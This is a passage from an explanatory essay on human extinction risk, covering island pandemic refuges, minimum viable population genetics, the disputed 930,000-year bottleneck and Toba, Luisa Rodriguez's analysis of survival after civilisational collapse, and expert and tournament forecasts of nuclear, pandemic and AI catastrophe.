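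If that is right, mirror bacteria could spread through soil and water as well as through living hosts. The final-size equation would not describe them, because people could catch them from their surroundings without an infected person nearby. A fall in the human population would do little to slow them, and they could damage the food supply. However, nobody is known to have created a mirror bacterium, so the warning depends on what biologists can infer about how one would grow and how immune systems would respond.

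### Islands as pandemic refuges

Distance can still save whole communities from a disease that spreads from person to person. Suppose there are 100 isolated communities and each independently has a 90 percent chance of becoming infected. The chance that the disease reaches all of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. In practice the chances aren't independent, because the same ships may visit many islands, and an infection with no early symptoms could pass the same border checks everywhere.

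Before their work on nuclear winter, Boyd and Wilson compared 20 island states in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (2020). Each state had more than 250,000 people and no land borders. They ranked the states on location, population, resources and society, and Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. Japan and Malta came well behind, despite being relatively rich.

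*Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) also ranked the same three countries highest. It combined 14 measures into a score from 0 to 1 and gave Australia 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. Islands also did relatively well in the early months of Covid-19, which supports the idea of using them as refuges. But Covid-19 killed only a small share of the people it infected, so it was a much milder test than the pandemic these refuges are meant to survive.

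All three countries were also among the five that could feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter. In a pandemic their farms would have normal sunlight and temperatures but would still lose imported fuel and spare parts.

Timing matters more than any of these scores. An island that closes its borders a week after the first infected traveller lands may gain nothing from its farmland or good government. Boyd and Wilson acknowledged that their first ranking had largely left out how quickly a country could close its borders. They also suggested that Tasmania, Japan's Hokkaido or New Zealand's South Island might be better refuges than whole countries, since a smaller island could shut itself off if the disease reached the rest of the nation. Any refuge would have to stay closed until the disease had disappeared elsewhere or its people had a vaccine. If animals outside continued to carry the disease,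 that could take many years.

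## How small a human population can recover

If a war or pandemic left only a few isolated communities alive, humanity's future would depend on whether they were large enough to last. Researchers who estimate a minimum viable population choose what chance of survival to require and over what period, so the same group can be above one published minimum and below another.

Inbreeding is the best-known danger to a small group. Most people carry a few harmful gene variants that have little effect when paired with a working copy of the same gene. Relatives often carry the same variants, so their children are more likely to inherit two faulty copies. In a group of a few dozen people, nearly everyone is related within a few generations.

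Chance also matters more in small populations. In a generation of 20 children, the chance that five or fewer are girls is about 1 in 50, and that would sharply reduce the number of births 20 years later. In a generation of 200, the chance that a quarter or fewer are girls is negligible.

A local disaster can kill a whole group, however healthy it is. If a settlement has a 1 percent chance each year of a flood, fire or epidemic that nobody survives, its chance of lasting a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Adding people to the same settlement wouldn't change that, but founding a second one elsewhere would improve the chance that somebody survives.

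### How fast a small group loses genetic variation

Biologists assess inbreeding using a population's effective size rather than its head count, because some people have many children and others have none. The effective size is the size of an idealised breeding population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one. For example, if 5 men father all the children of 45 women, this group of 50 has an effective size of 18.

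The average share of genetic variation lost after *t* generations is

1 − (1 − 1/2*N*)^*t*

where *N* is the effective population size. Each person has two copies of most genes, so a population of *N* has 2*N* copies. Any two copies in the next generation have a 1 in 2*N* chance of descending from the same one, and the population loses that share of its variation each generation.

A population with an effective size of 50 loses 1 percent of its remaining genetic variation each generation. After ten generations, or nearly 300 years, it still has about 90.4 percent of the original variation (0.99¹⁰).

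| Effective size | Lost after 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 40 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 87% |
| 50 | 1% | 9.6% | 33% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The loss of genetic diversity slows as soon as the group grows. If an effective population of 50 doubled every generation, it would lose 1 percent of its diversity in the first generation, 0.5 percent in the second, 0.25 percent in the third and so on, for a total of about 2 percent. A group that grows quickly can therefore start very small without losing much.

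Hunters nearly wiped out the northern elephant seal in the 19th century. *Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event*, which analysed DNA from 96 seals, estimates that the effective population fell from about 12,900 to about 6 and stayed there for six generations. By the formula, that would have removed about 41 percent of the species' genetic variation. More than 200,000 seals are alive now, and the researchers found no sign that inbreeding was harming the ones they examined. But this example may make recovery look more likely than it is, because species that shrank as far and died out left no living descendants to examine.

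### Why the published minimums differ

The oldest thresholds are genetic. In 1980 conservation biologists proposed that an effective size of 50 would prevent severe inbreeding in the short term, and that 500 would preserve enough variation for a species to keep adapting. According to *We're sorry, but 50/500 is still too few* (2014), a post on the conservation biology blog ConservationBytes, populations have on average one effective individual for every five to ten counted, so the rule requires roughly 250 to 500 individuals for the short term and 2,500 to 5,000 for the long term. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook later argued for doubling both effective sizes.

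Other estimates come mostly from simulations of whole populations, which can include bad years and disasters as well as inbreeding. *Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, 2007) collected published estimates for 212 species and adjusted them to one standard, a 99 percent chance of lasting 40 generations, which for humans is at least 1,000 years. The median was 4,169 individuals, or 3,876 for the 95 mammals. *Minimum viable population sizes and global extinction risk are unrelated* (Brook, Traill and Bradshaw, 2006) covered 1,198 species and found a median of 1,377, but required only a 90 percent chance of lasting 100 years.

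Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, estimates that at least 100 to 1,000 people, with enough of both sexes, would be needed for the genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Her range covers only genetic diversity, so it doesn't include a margin for famines or storms. She points out that a smaller group would be more likely to die out, but not certain to.

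In the equation that Traill and colleagues used to adjust their estimates, raising the required chance of survival from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the minimum population by about 8.6, and extending the period from 4 generations to 40 multiplies it by about 2.7. Dividing 4,169 by both numbers gives about 180. By this reckoning, a group of that size would have a 90 percent chance of lasting 4 generations, or roughly a century, which is consistent with the range Rodriguez gives. The conversion is very rough, because the factors in the equation explain only about 6 percent of the variation between estimates. The 2006 median of 1,377 also suggests that 180 is too low.

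None of these medians was calculated for humans, and there is no reliable way to adjust them. Traill's group tested whether body weight, generation length, number of young and other traits could predict a species' minimum, and found that they explained little. It concluded that the minimum depends on each population's circumstances. But it considered the concept of a minimum appropriate for populations that have crashed and then stabilised at a low number, as survivors of a catastrophe would have done.

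A catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99995 percent of humanity to leave fewer than 4,169 survivors, the larger figure. The five island countries that could feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter have more than 7,000 times that many people.

### Communities with few founders

About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews are alive today. Rodriguez cites a 2014 genetic study that traced them to a population of about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of Tay-Sachs disease, Gaucher disease, breast cancer and several other illnesses, but their population still grew by an average of 1.3 to 1.7 percent a year. The 350 is an effective size inferred from modern DNA, so the actual community was probably larger. It also lived among millions of other Europeans and could trade with them. This is good evidence that a population can withstand the genetic harm of having few founders,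 but not that 350 people could survive alone.

Pitcairn Island, in the South Pacific, is a closer test of that. In 1790 fewer than 30 people settled there, Polynesians and mutineers from the British ship *Bounty*. Within about ten years, violence and illness had killed every man but one. Most of the women survived, along with more than 20 children, and by 1856 the population was nearly 200. Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, has about 240 people, most of them descended from some 15 settlers. They have an unusually high rate of asthma, which a few of the founders seem to have had. Passing ships occasionally brought help and goods to both islands.

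Small communities also fail, though they leave fewer records. Polynesians lived on Pitcairn centuries before the mutineers arrived in 1790, but they were gone by then, and nobody knows whether they died or left. The Neanderthals, a branch of humanity that lived across much of Europe and western Asia, recovered from one collapse but later disappeared as a separate group. According to *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026), their effective population grew after an earlier bottleneck, then fell rapidly from about 45,000 years ago to a minimum some 3,000 years later. Some of their DNA survives in people alive today because of interbreeding.

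### The disputed bottleneck of 930,000 years ago

A genetic bottleneck is a period when a population's effective size is very small. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, used DNA from 3,154 living people to estimate that their ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between roughly 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. At the usual ratio of breeding to total individuals in wild animals, that would mean a total population of 6,400 to 12,800. If the estimate is right, a population not much larger than the median from Traill's group lasted for about 117,000 years.

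Hu's group used a new method called FitCoal. It starts with the number of genetic variants that appear once in a sample of people, the number that appear twice, and so on. Past changes in population size affect these numbers, and FitCoal looks for the population history that fits them best.

In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya* (2024), Deng, Nielsen and Song argued that the bottleneck was probably a statistical artefact. Hu's group had found it in African populations but not in others, yet all these populations had the same ancestors until less than 400,000 years ago, so a bottleneck 900,000 years ago should appear in all of them. They also constructed a population history with only a mild decline, which produced almost the same tally as the severe bottleneck. When they tested three methods on DNA simulated from that history, two roughly recovered the mild decline,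 while FitCoal wrongly inferred a sharp bottleneck. The paper first appeared as a preprint, and IFLScience reports that the journal *Genetics* later published it.

Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, also found that a model with the bottleneck fitted the data worse than one without it. The FitCoal team defended its result in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), the team showed that FitCoal calculates the expected tally faster and more accurately than other methods. This improvement does not by itself answer Deng's objection that very different histories can produce nearly the same tally.

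Fossils don't settle the question either. *Did our ancestors nearly die out?* (Ashton and Stringer, 2023), a commentary on the original study, notes that there are few fossils or archaeological sites from the period, and that it was too long ago for researchers to recover ancient DNA. The Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* points out that researchers have found human fossils from around that time in many parts of the world, which suggests that any crash was limited in extent. Hu's group replied that people living in Europe and Asia then may not have been ancestors of anyone alive today. If so, other humans were still living elsewhere while our own ancestors were few.

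The evidence for a crash to 1,280 is therefore weak. A milder decline is easier to believe. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage*, an earlier study, assumed that the effective population suddenly fell tenfold, from about 100,000 to 10,000, and estimated only the date of the drop, roughly a million years ago.

### Why a bottleneck need not be a catastrophe

A small effective population size, inferred from genes, does not by itself show that many people died. When a few migrants start a new population, they carry only part of the original group's genetic variation, even if everyone they left behind is thriving. For example, *Indigenous Arabs are descendants of the earliest split from ancient Eurasian populations* found that the effective size of some non-African populations was lowest about 60,000 years ago, and linked this to the migration out of Africa. African populations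 had a much milder decline, so humanity as a whole was not close to extinction.

Population structure can also mislead researchers, because most methods assume that people could choose partners from the entire population. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) explains that a divided population can produce the same genetic pattern as one that changed in size. In its preferred model, two ancestral groups separated about 1.5 million years ago and mixed again about 300,000 years ago. The group that supplied about 80 percent of modern people's ancestry went through a severe bottleneck just after the split, but the other had an effective size of about 39,000. The paper tentatively suggests that the bottleneck occurred because a small number of migrants started a new population.

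A real catastrophe could also leave almost no genetic trace. If a disaster reduced the effective population to 1,280 for one generation and the survivors then multiplied quickly, the formula gives a loss of about 0.04 percent of genetic diversity. If the population stayed at 1,280 for 117,000 years, or about 4,900 generations, the loss would be about 85 percent, before counting new mutations. Genomes therefore preserve much better evidence of long periods with few people than of sudden disasters.

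### The Toba eruption

The best-known supposed near-extinction followed the eruption of Toba, a huge volcano in Sumatra, Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. In the 1990s some researchers proposed that its ash and sulphur had caused a volcanic winter that killed all but a few thousand people. The idea seemed to explain why human genetic diversity is so low, and the eruption fell within the long period when the ancestors of non-Africans were few.

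The match between the Toba eruption and the genetic decline is weaker than it looks, because a volcanic winter would have lasted years while the decline lasted tens of thousands of years. In 2018 Chad Yost and colleagues used mud from the bottom of Lake Malawi, in East Africa, to test whether the eruption brought a severe winter to the region. Glass from Toba marked the layer from the time of the eruption, and they counted charcoal and microscopic plant remains in samples that each covered less than ten years. Some mountain plants may have died back, but the lowland vegetation changed no more than usual, and a severe winter should have changed it more. At Pinnacle Point, on the South African coast, archaeologists found Toba glass among remains left by people who kept living there after the eruption.

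Toba may have been disastrous for people closer to the volcano. But Africa had the largest human population at the time, and the evidence from Malawi and South Africa makes a near-extinction there unlikely.

### Hunter-gatherers and people who depend on industry

People lived by hunting and gathering for hundreds of thousands of years, through ice ages and in very different climates, so humans can survive without electricity, factories or even farms. It is less clear whether people who grew up with those things could, because hunter-gatherers learned from childhood which plants were safe, where to find water and how to make tools.

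Rodriguez gives several examples of well-equipped explorers who died because they lacked such knowledge. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died after their ships became trapped in the Arctic, where Inuit had hunted for generations. Most of the leading party of the Burke and Wills expedition died in Australia, and most of the Narváez expedition died after landing in Florida. Both places had plenty of food for people who knew how to find and prepare it.

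Explorers are an imperfect comparison too, because they were in unfamiliar country and had little time to learn. Many survivors of a global catastrophe would be at home, with metal tools, seeds, farm animals and books, and some would already know how to farm. But wild game is much scarcer than in prehistory, and a nuclear winter could kill crops and livestock before people had learned to live without modern supplies. Prehistoric bands could also find partners and help among their neighbours, so their long survival isn't evidence that one isolated band of 50 could have done the same.

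## Whether scattered survivors would die out

An isolated band of 50 people would probably die out, but if a catastrophe left a thousand such bands, humanity would go extinct only if all of them died out. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (Rodriguez, 2020) is one of the most detailed attempts to judge how likely that is. Rodriguez assumed that industrial farming, water, power and government had stopped working everywhere for more than six months, and asked whether the survivors would die out within about a generation. She called her work a first step. She spent at most ten hours on any one question, and only about an hour on some.

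### Losses of 50, 90 and 99.99 percent

Rodriguez imagined three catastrophes. The last column of the table quotes her on how likely each would be to lead fairly directly to extinction.

| Share killed | Initial survivors | Other damage | People she expected to live on | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Roughly 10 to 100 million, possibly more | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
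| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, plus biological weapons | Probably tens of thousands | "Fairly unlikely" |

In each case, the survivors would first live on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. This "grace period", a term she took from the author Lewis Dartnell, would give them time to learn to farm or fish. The fewer the survivors, the longer it would last. Four billion people would use up the stocks in several months to a year, and she expected them to fight over food until most had died. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest goods would in theory last 50 years, so the length of the grace period would depend on how long the goods keep.

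Rodriguez's figures for supplies are weak, as she acknowledged. A year later she told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, that food shared among half of humanity would last only days or weeks. She also expected petrol to stay usable for about five years, but a reader who commented on her work estimated three to six months.

Another reader thought she was far too pessimistic about the 50 percent case. If half of humanity died, each survivor would have twice as much stored food, good farmland and accessible fuel, and the remaining workers could run the better half of the farms and power stations. A third reader replied that frightened workers might stay at home during such a pandemic, so industry could stop anyway. Both sides expected a great many survivors, so their disagreement greatly affects the expected death toll but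 not the risk of extinction.

For the 90 percent case, Rodriguez assumed that a nuclear war destroyed 55 percent of all stocks, since about 55 percent of people live in countries that have nuclear weapons or belong to a nuclear alliance. She expected farming to remain possible in parts of the Southern Hemisphere, and later crop simulations for Australia and New Zealand support this. One reader took "very unlikely" to mean a chance of 1 to 10 percent and thought even that was too high. About 800 million people were alive in 1750, and they had much poorer crops.

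In the 99.99 percent case, the survivors might be in groups too small to last on their own. If 80,000 bands of ten people were spread evenly over the Earth's 149 million km² of land, each would have about 1,860 km² to itself, a square 43 km across. For groups of 100, the square would be 136 km across. Rodriguez expected people to meet at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, or to signal with fires and improvised radios. Her calculation ignored seas and mountains, and it assumed that people wanted to find one another. They might hide instead, for fear of disease or attack, but she doubted that thousands of groups would all do so for a whole generation. (One sentence in her post calls extinction "fairly likely" in this case. As a commenter pointed out, that contradicts the rest of the post, so it is almost certainly a slip.)

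Her best guess, which she did not calculate, was that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even before allowing for climate damage. Both numbers are above the median minimum viable population of about 4,200 for other species, so she worried less about inbreeding than about failed harvests and natural disasters wiping out the few remaining groups. In the 2021 interview, she sounded more optimistic about 80,000 survivors. She thought they would probably live in groups of about 5,000 in many different places, and found it hard to imagine all of them dying.

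### The chance that every group fails

Suppose there are *n* groups, and each has a chance *p* of dying out, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all of them die out is

*p*^*n*

Rodriguez used this to test how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. The table applies it to 800,000 survivors, and the last column gives the value of *p* at which the chance of extinction reaches 50%.

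| Groups | People in each | All die out if *p* = 0.99 | All die out if *p* = 0.9 | Even chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,000 | About 1 in 3,000 | Negligible | *p* = 0.9991 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 45% | About 1 in 4,600 | *p* = 0.991 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 92% | 43% | *p* = 0.917 |

A group of 100,000 survivors should be much harder to wipe out than a group of 1,000. If every group is assumed to have the same chance of failure, dividing a fixed number of survivors into larger groups raises the calculated risk of extinction only because there are fewer groups. Rodriguez put the chance of failure at no more than 90 percent for a group of 10,000 and 80 percent for a group of 100,000. With eight groups of 100,000 that fail independently, the chance of extinction is at most about 17 percent (0.8⁸).

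She warned that these sums understate the danger if the groups' fates are linked. A small change to the formula shows by how much. Suppose that with probability *c* some common cause kills every group, and that otherwise they succeed or fail independently. The chance of extinction is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*^*n*

If *c* is only 0.01, the chance that all 800 groups die out rises about 32-fold, from about 1 in 3,000 to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00032 = 0.0103, or 1 in 97. The common cause accounts for nearly all of that. For 80 groups, the chance rises only from 44.8 to 45.3 percent, and for eight it hardly changes. The common cause therefore adds most when the calculation that assumes independence gives the lowest chance of extinction. Adding more groups can't bring the total below *c*.

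Such a cause would also be hard to detect by considering one group at a time. In this example, it raises each group's chance of dying out only from 99 to 99.01 percent.

Uncertainty about *p* has a similar effect. Suppose nobody knows how hard life would be after the catastrophe, and *p* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.999. The average is 0.9495, and 800 independent groups with that chance of failure would practically never all fail. But harsher conditions would affect every group, so the overall chance of extinction is 0.5 × 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 22 percent.

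Known differences between the groups, by contrast, lower the chance of extinction. If 79 groups are certain to die out and the 80th, on a well-placed island, has a 20 percent chance of doing so, the average is still 99 percent. But the chance that all 80 die out is 20 percent, instead of the 45 percent it would be if each group independently had a 99 percent chance.

### What the survivors would have in common

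The dispute is therefore mainly about how far the same threats would affect every group at once. Most natural disasters are local. Rodriguez found that the deadliest year for them in the last century was 1931, when they killed just over 3.5 million people, under 0.2 percent of humanity. She also argued that a collapse would make groups more independent. Without trade or travel, a crop failure or epidemic in one place would no longer affect others, much as distant societies kept thriving after the Western Roman Empire fell.

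Nuclear winter is different because it would affect everyone, though not equally. It might also drive the survivors into one region where food still grew, where a single drought or war could affect them all. Rodriguez added that people everywhere might respond to the catastrophe with the same shock and distrust, which would make cooperation harder.

Distance also offers less protection from people who are looking for survivors. The reader who thought Rodriguez too gloomy about a pandemic also thought that the risk of extinction from wars fought with weapons of mass destruction lay mainly in some future war with far larger arsenals. In that war, the two sides would use millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapon and billions of drones that hunted survivors, even in bunkers. Nobody has ever had such arsenals, but the scenario is an example of a strong common cause.

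Survivors could also die because they lack practical knowledge. This helped to kill members of the Franklin expedition in the Arctic and the Burke and Wills expedition in Australia. Rodriguez took the details from Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Inuit knew how to find seals' breathing holes in the ice, and which old sea ice had lost enough salt to drink when melted. Aboriginal Australians knew how to prepare nardoo, a desert plant that slowly depletes the body's vitamin B1 if people don't process it correctly. If nearly all the survivors of a catastrophe were as ignorant as the explorers, hundreds of separate groups could make the same kind of fatal mistake.

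But between 1 and 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers, who grow most of what they eat. If a catastrophe killed 99.99 percent of all people, and farmers died at the same rate as everyone else, 100,000 to 200,000 farmers would be left, an eighth to a quarter of all survivors. They could feed themselves and teach others. Rodriguez also searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that the explorers had lacked, and found nearly all of it or a close substitute.

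This is a good answer for a pandemic, which wouldn't change the climate. It is less convincing for a nuclear winter, when a farmer's knowledge of local crops and seasons might no longer apply and seed suited to the new conditions might be on another continent. Rodriguez had cited David Denkenberger, the director of ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, as one of the experts who didn't expect extinction even in severe darkness. Denkenberger confirmed this in a comment, but considered the probability "non-negligible".

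### Second disasters, war and slow decline

The main criticism in the comments was that Rodriguez had considered only fairly direct routes to extinction. She had set aside the possibility that a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation would eventually end the species. One commenter worried more about these indirect routes, because a collapse might lead to further wars or to people developing dangerous technologies they were less able to control.

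The same commenter thought it unclear whether her estimates allowed for continuing war, since she discussed weapons of mass destruction only in the 90 percent case. She had doubted that people who could barely feed themselves could use such weapons. The commenter replied that survivors might regain the ability to use them before they rebuilt treaties, a balance of power or reliable chains of command. A partial collapse could be more dangerous than a complete one, because some groups would never lose their weapons.

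Rodriguez expected most fighting to stop once there was enough food for the survivors. Several readers were less sure, because people also fight for power, for revenge, or out of fear that the other side will strike first. One reader expected survivors to live by scavenging from a shrinking stock of goods, which would favour warlords over farmers. Sociologists have found that people usually cooperate after earthquakes and storms, but those survivors can expect help from outside. Even so, the commenter who pressed the point about war agreed that fighting without weapons of mass destruction was unlikely to reduce the population below a viable size.

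In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez considered an unrelated second disaster. A huge volcanic eruption or asteroid impact in the ten years or so when survivors were weakest would be an extraordinary coincidence. The chance increases if recovery takes longer, but she thought people would regain industry within a couple of thousand years at most, because they would have old tools and books and would know that such technology was possible. (She admitted that knowing isn't always enough. Roman concrete was there for anyone to examine, but by her account nobody used concrete in its modern form until about 1800.)

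She and her interviewer also reasoned that natural disasters that could end the species must be rare, since humans survived as hunter-gatherers for at least 100,000 years. If the natural risk were as high as 1 in 100,000 a year, it would add up to about 2 percent over 2,000 years and nearly 10 percent over 10,000.

A few thousand survivors would be more vulnerable until their population had grown. At 1 percent a year, 8,000 people would become 8 million in about 700 years. At 0.1 percent, closer to the long-run growth of early farming societies, the same growth would take 6,900 years.

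A slow decline would need a lasting cause. The indigenous population of the Americas shrank by about 2 percent a year on average for more than a century after 1492. At that rate, 800,000 people would take about 330 years, or 11 generations, to fall below 1,000, and every group would have to keep shrinking throughout. If even one group began to grow, it could reverse the decline. In the Americas, newcomers kept bringing diseases and conquest, but after a global catastrophe there would be no outside population to do the same.

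Rodriguez still worried that people might rebuild industry, fight another war with new weapons and collapse again, repeating the cycle until a natural disaster wiped them out while they were weak. Estimating the probability of that would require predicting the politics of societies that don't yet exist, but this difficulty doesn't make the outcome likely. Her critics were right that humanity could still die out in these slower ways even if direct extinction is unlikely. However, they described how each might happen without giving evidence that any was likely.

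## Expert estimates and forecasts

Rodriguez mostly used phrases such as "very unlikely" rather than numbers. Others have estimated the chance of extinction at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 30. Much of that variation comes from people answering different questions.

Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked on the 2007 simulation of a nuclear winter with 150 Tg of soot, estimated the chance that such a winter would kill everyone. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, considered a war in which the major powers used their full arsenals. Carl Shulman, who studies existential risks, considered extinction caused by nuclear weapons "alone and directly" by the end of 2100. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts on global catastrophes in 2008, and Toby Ord gave figures for several hazards in *The Precipice* (2020).

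The largest set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters have a strong record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Rose Hadshar and the institute later compared the results with Ord's estimates.

| Source | Hazard | Outcome | Assumes the disaster happens? | By | Chance |
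|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | Nuclear winter with 150 Tg of soot | Extinction | Yes | No date | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Ladish | Full-scale war with about 14,000 warheads | Extinction | Yes | No date | Under 1% |
| Shulman | Nuclear weapons alone | Extinction | No | 2100 | Well below 0.1% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | All nuclear wars | Extinction | No | 2100 | 1% |
| Ord | Nuclear war | Existential catastrophe | No | 2120 | 0.1% |
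| Ord | Natural pandemics | Existential catastrophe | No | 2120 | 0.01% |
| Ord | Engineered pandemics | Existential catastrophe | No | 2120 | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons | Fewer than 5,000 people left | No | 2100 | 0.074% |
| Nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons | Fewer than 5,000 people left | No | 2100 | 0.55% |
| Superforecasters | Natural pathogens | Fewer than 5,000 people left | No | 2100 | 0.0018% |
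| Superforecasters | Engineered pathogens | Fewer than 5,000 people left | No | 2100 | 0.01% |

Oman and Ladish assumed the disaster would happen, which raises their figures relative to the others. Ord's figures include outcomes other than extinction, which raises them too.

### How Oman reached his estimate

Shulman put the question to Oman in 2012, and Oman reasoned from the Toba eruption, the closest comparison he knew of for such rapid cooling. Eruptions of that size must have happened many times in the past tens of millions of years without wiping out the ancestors of humans, so he concluded that the chance of extinction per event must be low and that modern technology should lower it further. He expected survivors to live mainly by fishing, and by farming with little or no fertiliser or fuel.

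He treated the Southern Hemisphere as decisive because the smoke in his simulation started in the north. He put the chance that the climate effects would be materially worse than Toba's at 20 to 30 percent in the north, but only 1 to 5 percent in the south. He assumed that humanity would need 1,000 to 5,000 survivors to recover.

Oman's estimates depend heavily on how likely extinction is if the south fares worse than it did after Toba. If there is a 5 percent chance of that happening, Oman's highest figure, 1 in 10,000, implies that the chance of extinction in those cases is at most 1 in 500. If it were 1 in 10 instead, the total would be 1 in 200, 50 times Oman's highest figure.

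The eruption record alone can't justify a figure as low as his. Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated in 2018 that eruptions of Toba's size happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years. Even at the highest rate, only about 170 would have happened in ten million years. If each had carried a 1 percent chance of ending the human line, the chance of surviving them all would still have been about 18 percent (0.99¹⁷⁰).

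Oman worried most that Toba might have cooled the world less than he had assumed, because if a milder eruption had nearly wiped people out, nuclear winter would be considerably more dangerous than he thought. Later evidence from Lake Malawi and South Africa makes that near-extinction unlikely. But if Toba was mild, surviving it is weaker evidence that people could survive something worse. The crop simulations for Australia and New Zealand from a decade later support his conclusion better than Toba does.

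Oman had never made an estimate of this kind and said he might be wrong. Two colleagues he consulted gave no numbers, but one thought the probability was "very close to 0" and the other very low.

### Larger arsenals and combined weapons

Ladish's "under 1 percent" is an upper limit, and he found Oman's much lower range quite plausible. He thought existing weapons could conceivably kill everyone only through their climate effects, and he doubted these would be as severe as Robock's group had found. He also pointed out that military planners know about nuclear winter and could avoid it by not targeting cities. One reader replied that planners might not care, because nuclear winter might hardly worsen the outcome for a government about to lose all its major cities. The reader added that such a government might also believe that only a threat to the enemy's cities would deter an attack.

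Shulman agreed that a war with current arsenals was very unlikely to cause extinction directly, but he warned that countries could build far larger ones. American military spending was more than $700 billion a year, about a thirtieth of the national economy, compared with about a tenth at its Cold War peak. Raising it to a tenth would bring it to $2.1 trillion a year. If half of that went to missiles costing $50 million each, the country could build 21,000 a year. With five warheads on each missile, it would have about a million warheads after ten years. Shulman thought China could do the same, and that AI and robotics might make even larger arsenals possible.

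Two arsenals of that size, at today's average of 0.2 megatons per warhead, would hold about 400,000 megatons. That is nearly half the 860,000 megatons that, by Martin's figures, would be needed for global fallout to deliver a lethal average dose, and eight times the total in Clark's calculation for cobalt bombs. Smoke would increase far less, because the number of cities that could burn is limited. When Shulman asked about an arsenal 100 times larger, Oman thought the extent of the Southern Hemisphere's involvement in the war would matter more. An arms race on this scale could therefore make radiation a threat to the species again, even if it made nuclear winter only somewhat worse.

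Shulman also worried that other weapons might be used alongside nuclear ones. The Soviet Union developed pandemic weapons for use in an all-out war, and each kind of weapon could weaken protection against the others. An island that could survive a nuclear winter by fishing and farming might not also survive an epidemic. His estimate of well below 0.1 percent excludes wars in which nuclear weapons were only one of several causes of extinction.

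Ladish accepted the point about larger arsenals and clarified in his text that he meant present ones. He estimated about a 3 percent chance that, over the next 70 years, countries would switch to weapons with longer-lasting fallout.

### The tournament's forecasts

The tournament's participants first made forecasts alone. They then debated in groups of superforecasters or experts and, after that, in mixed groups, and could revise their answers as they went. They estimated the chance that each hazard would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, as well as the chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives a rough idea of how often they thought a catastrophe would become an extinction. (It is only rough because the figures are medians, and the ratio of two medians may not match any one person's view.)

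| Hazard | Group | More than 10% killed by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinctions per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 1 in 15 |
| Nuclear weapons | Public survey | 10% | 2% | 1 in 5 |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 1 in 560 |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
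| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. In their forecasts, an AI catastrophe was therefore much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone.

The nuclear ratios are surprisingly high. Even the superforecasters' 1 in 54 is about 185 times Oman's highest figure, though Oman was considering one of the worst nuclear winters anyone has simulated and the tournament also counted much smaller catastrophes. The evidence on crops and refuges fits Oman's range better. Also, only 13 nuclear experts answered these questions in the tournament.

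The experts' estimate for a nuclear catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction was more than seven times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute thought this might mean the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some participants doubted that even a global nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter, while others thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one. Some also suspected that campaigning for arms control had influenced nuclear winter research, though they couldn't tell whether the campaigning or the frightening results had come first.

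Forecasters also had trouble estimating the chance of nuclear war. Most who looked for a historical rate of nuclear catastrophe put it at zero, because the 1945 bombings killed far less than a tenth of humanity, the threshold for a catastrophe. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team found that this choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis led some forecasters to raise their estimates, but nobody could say objectively how close each one had come to war.

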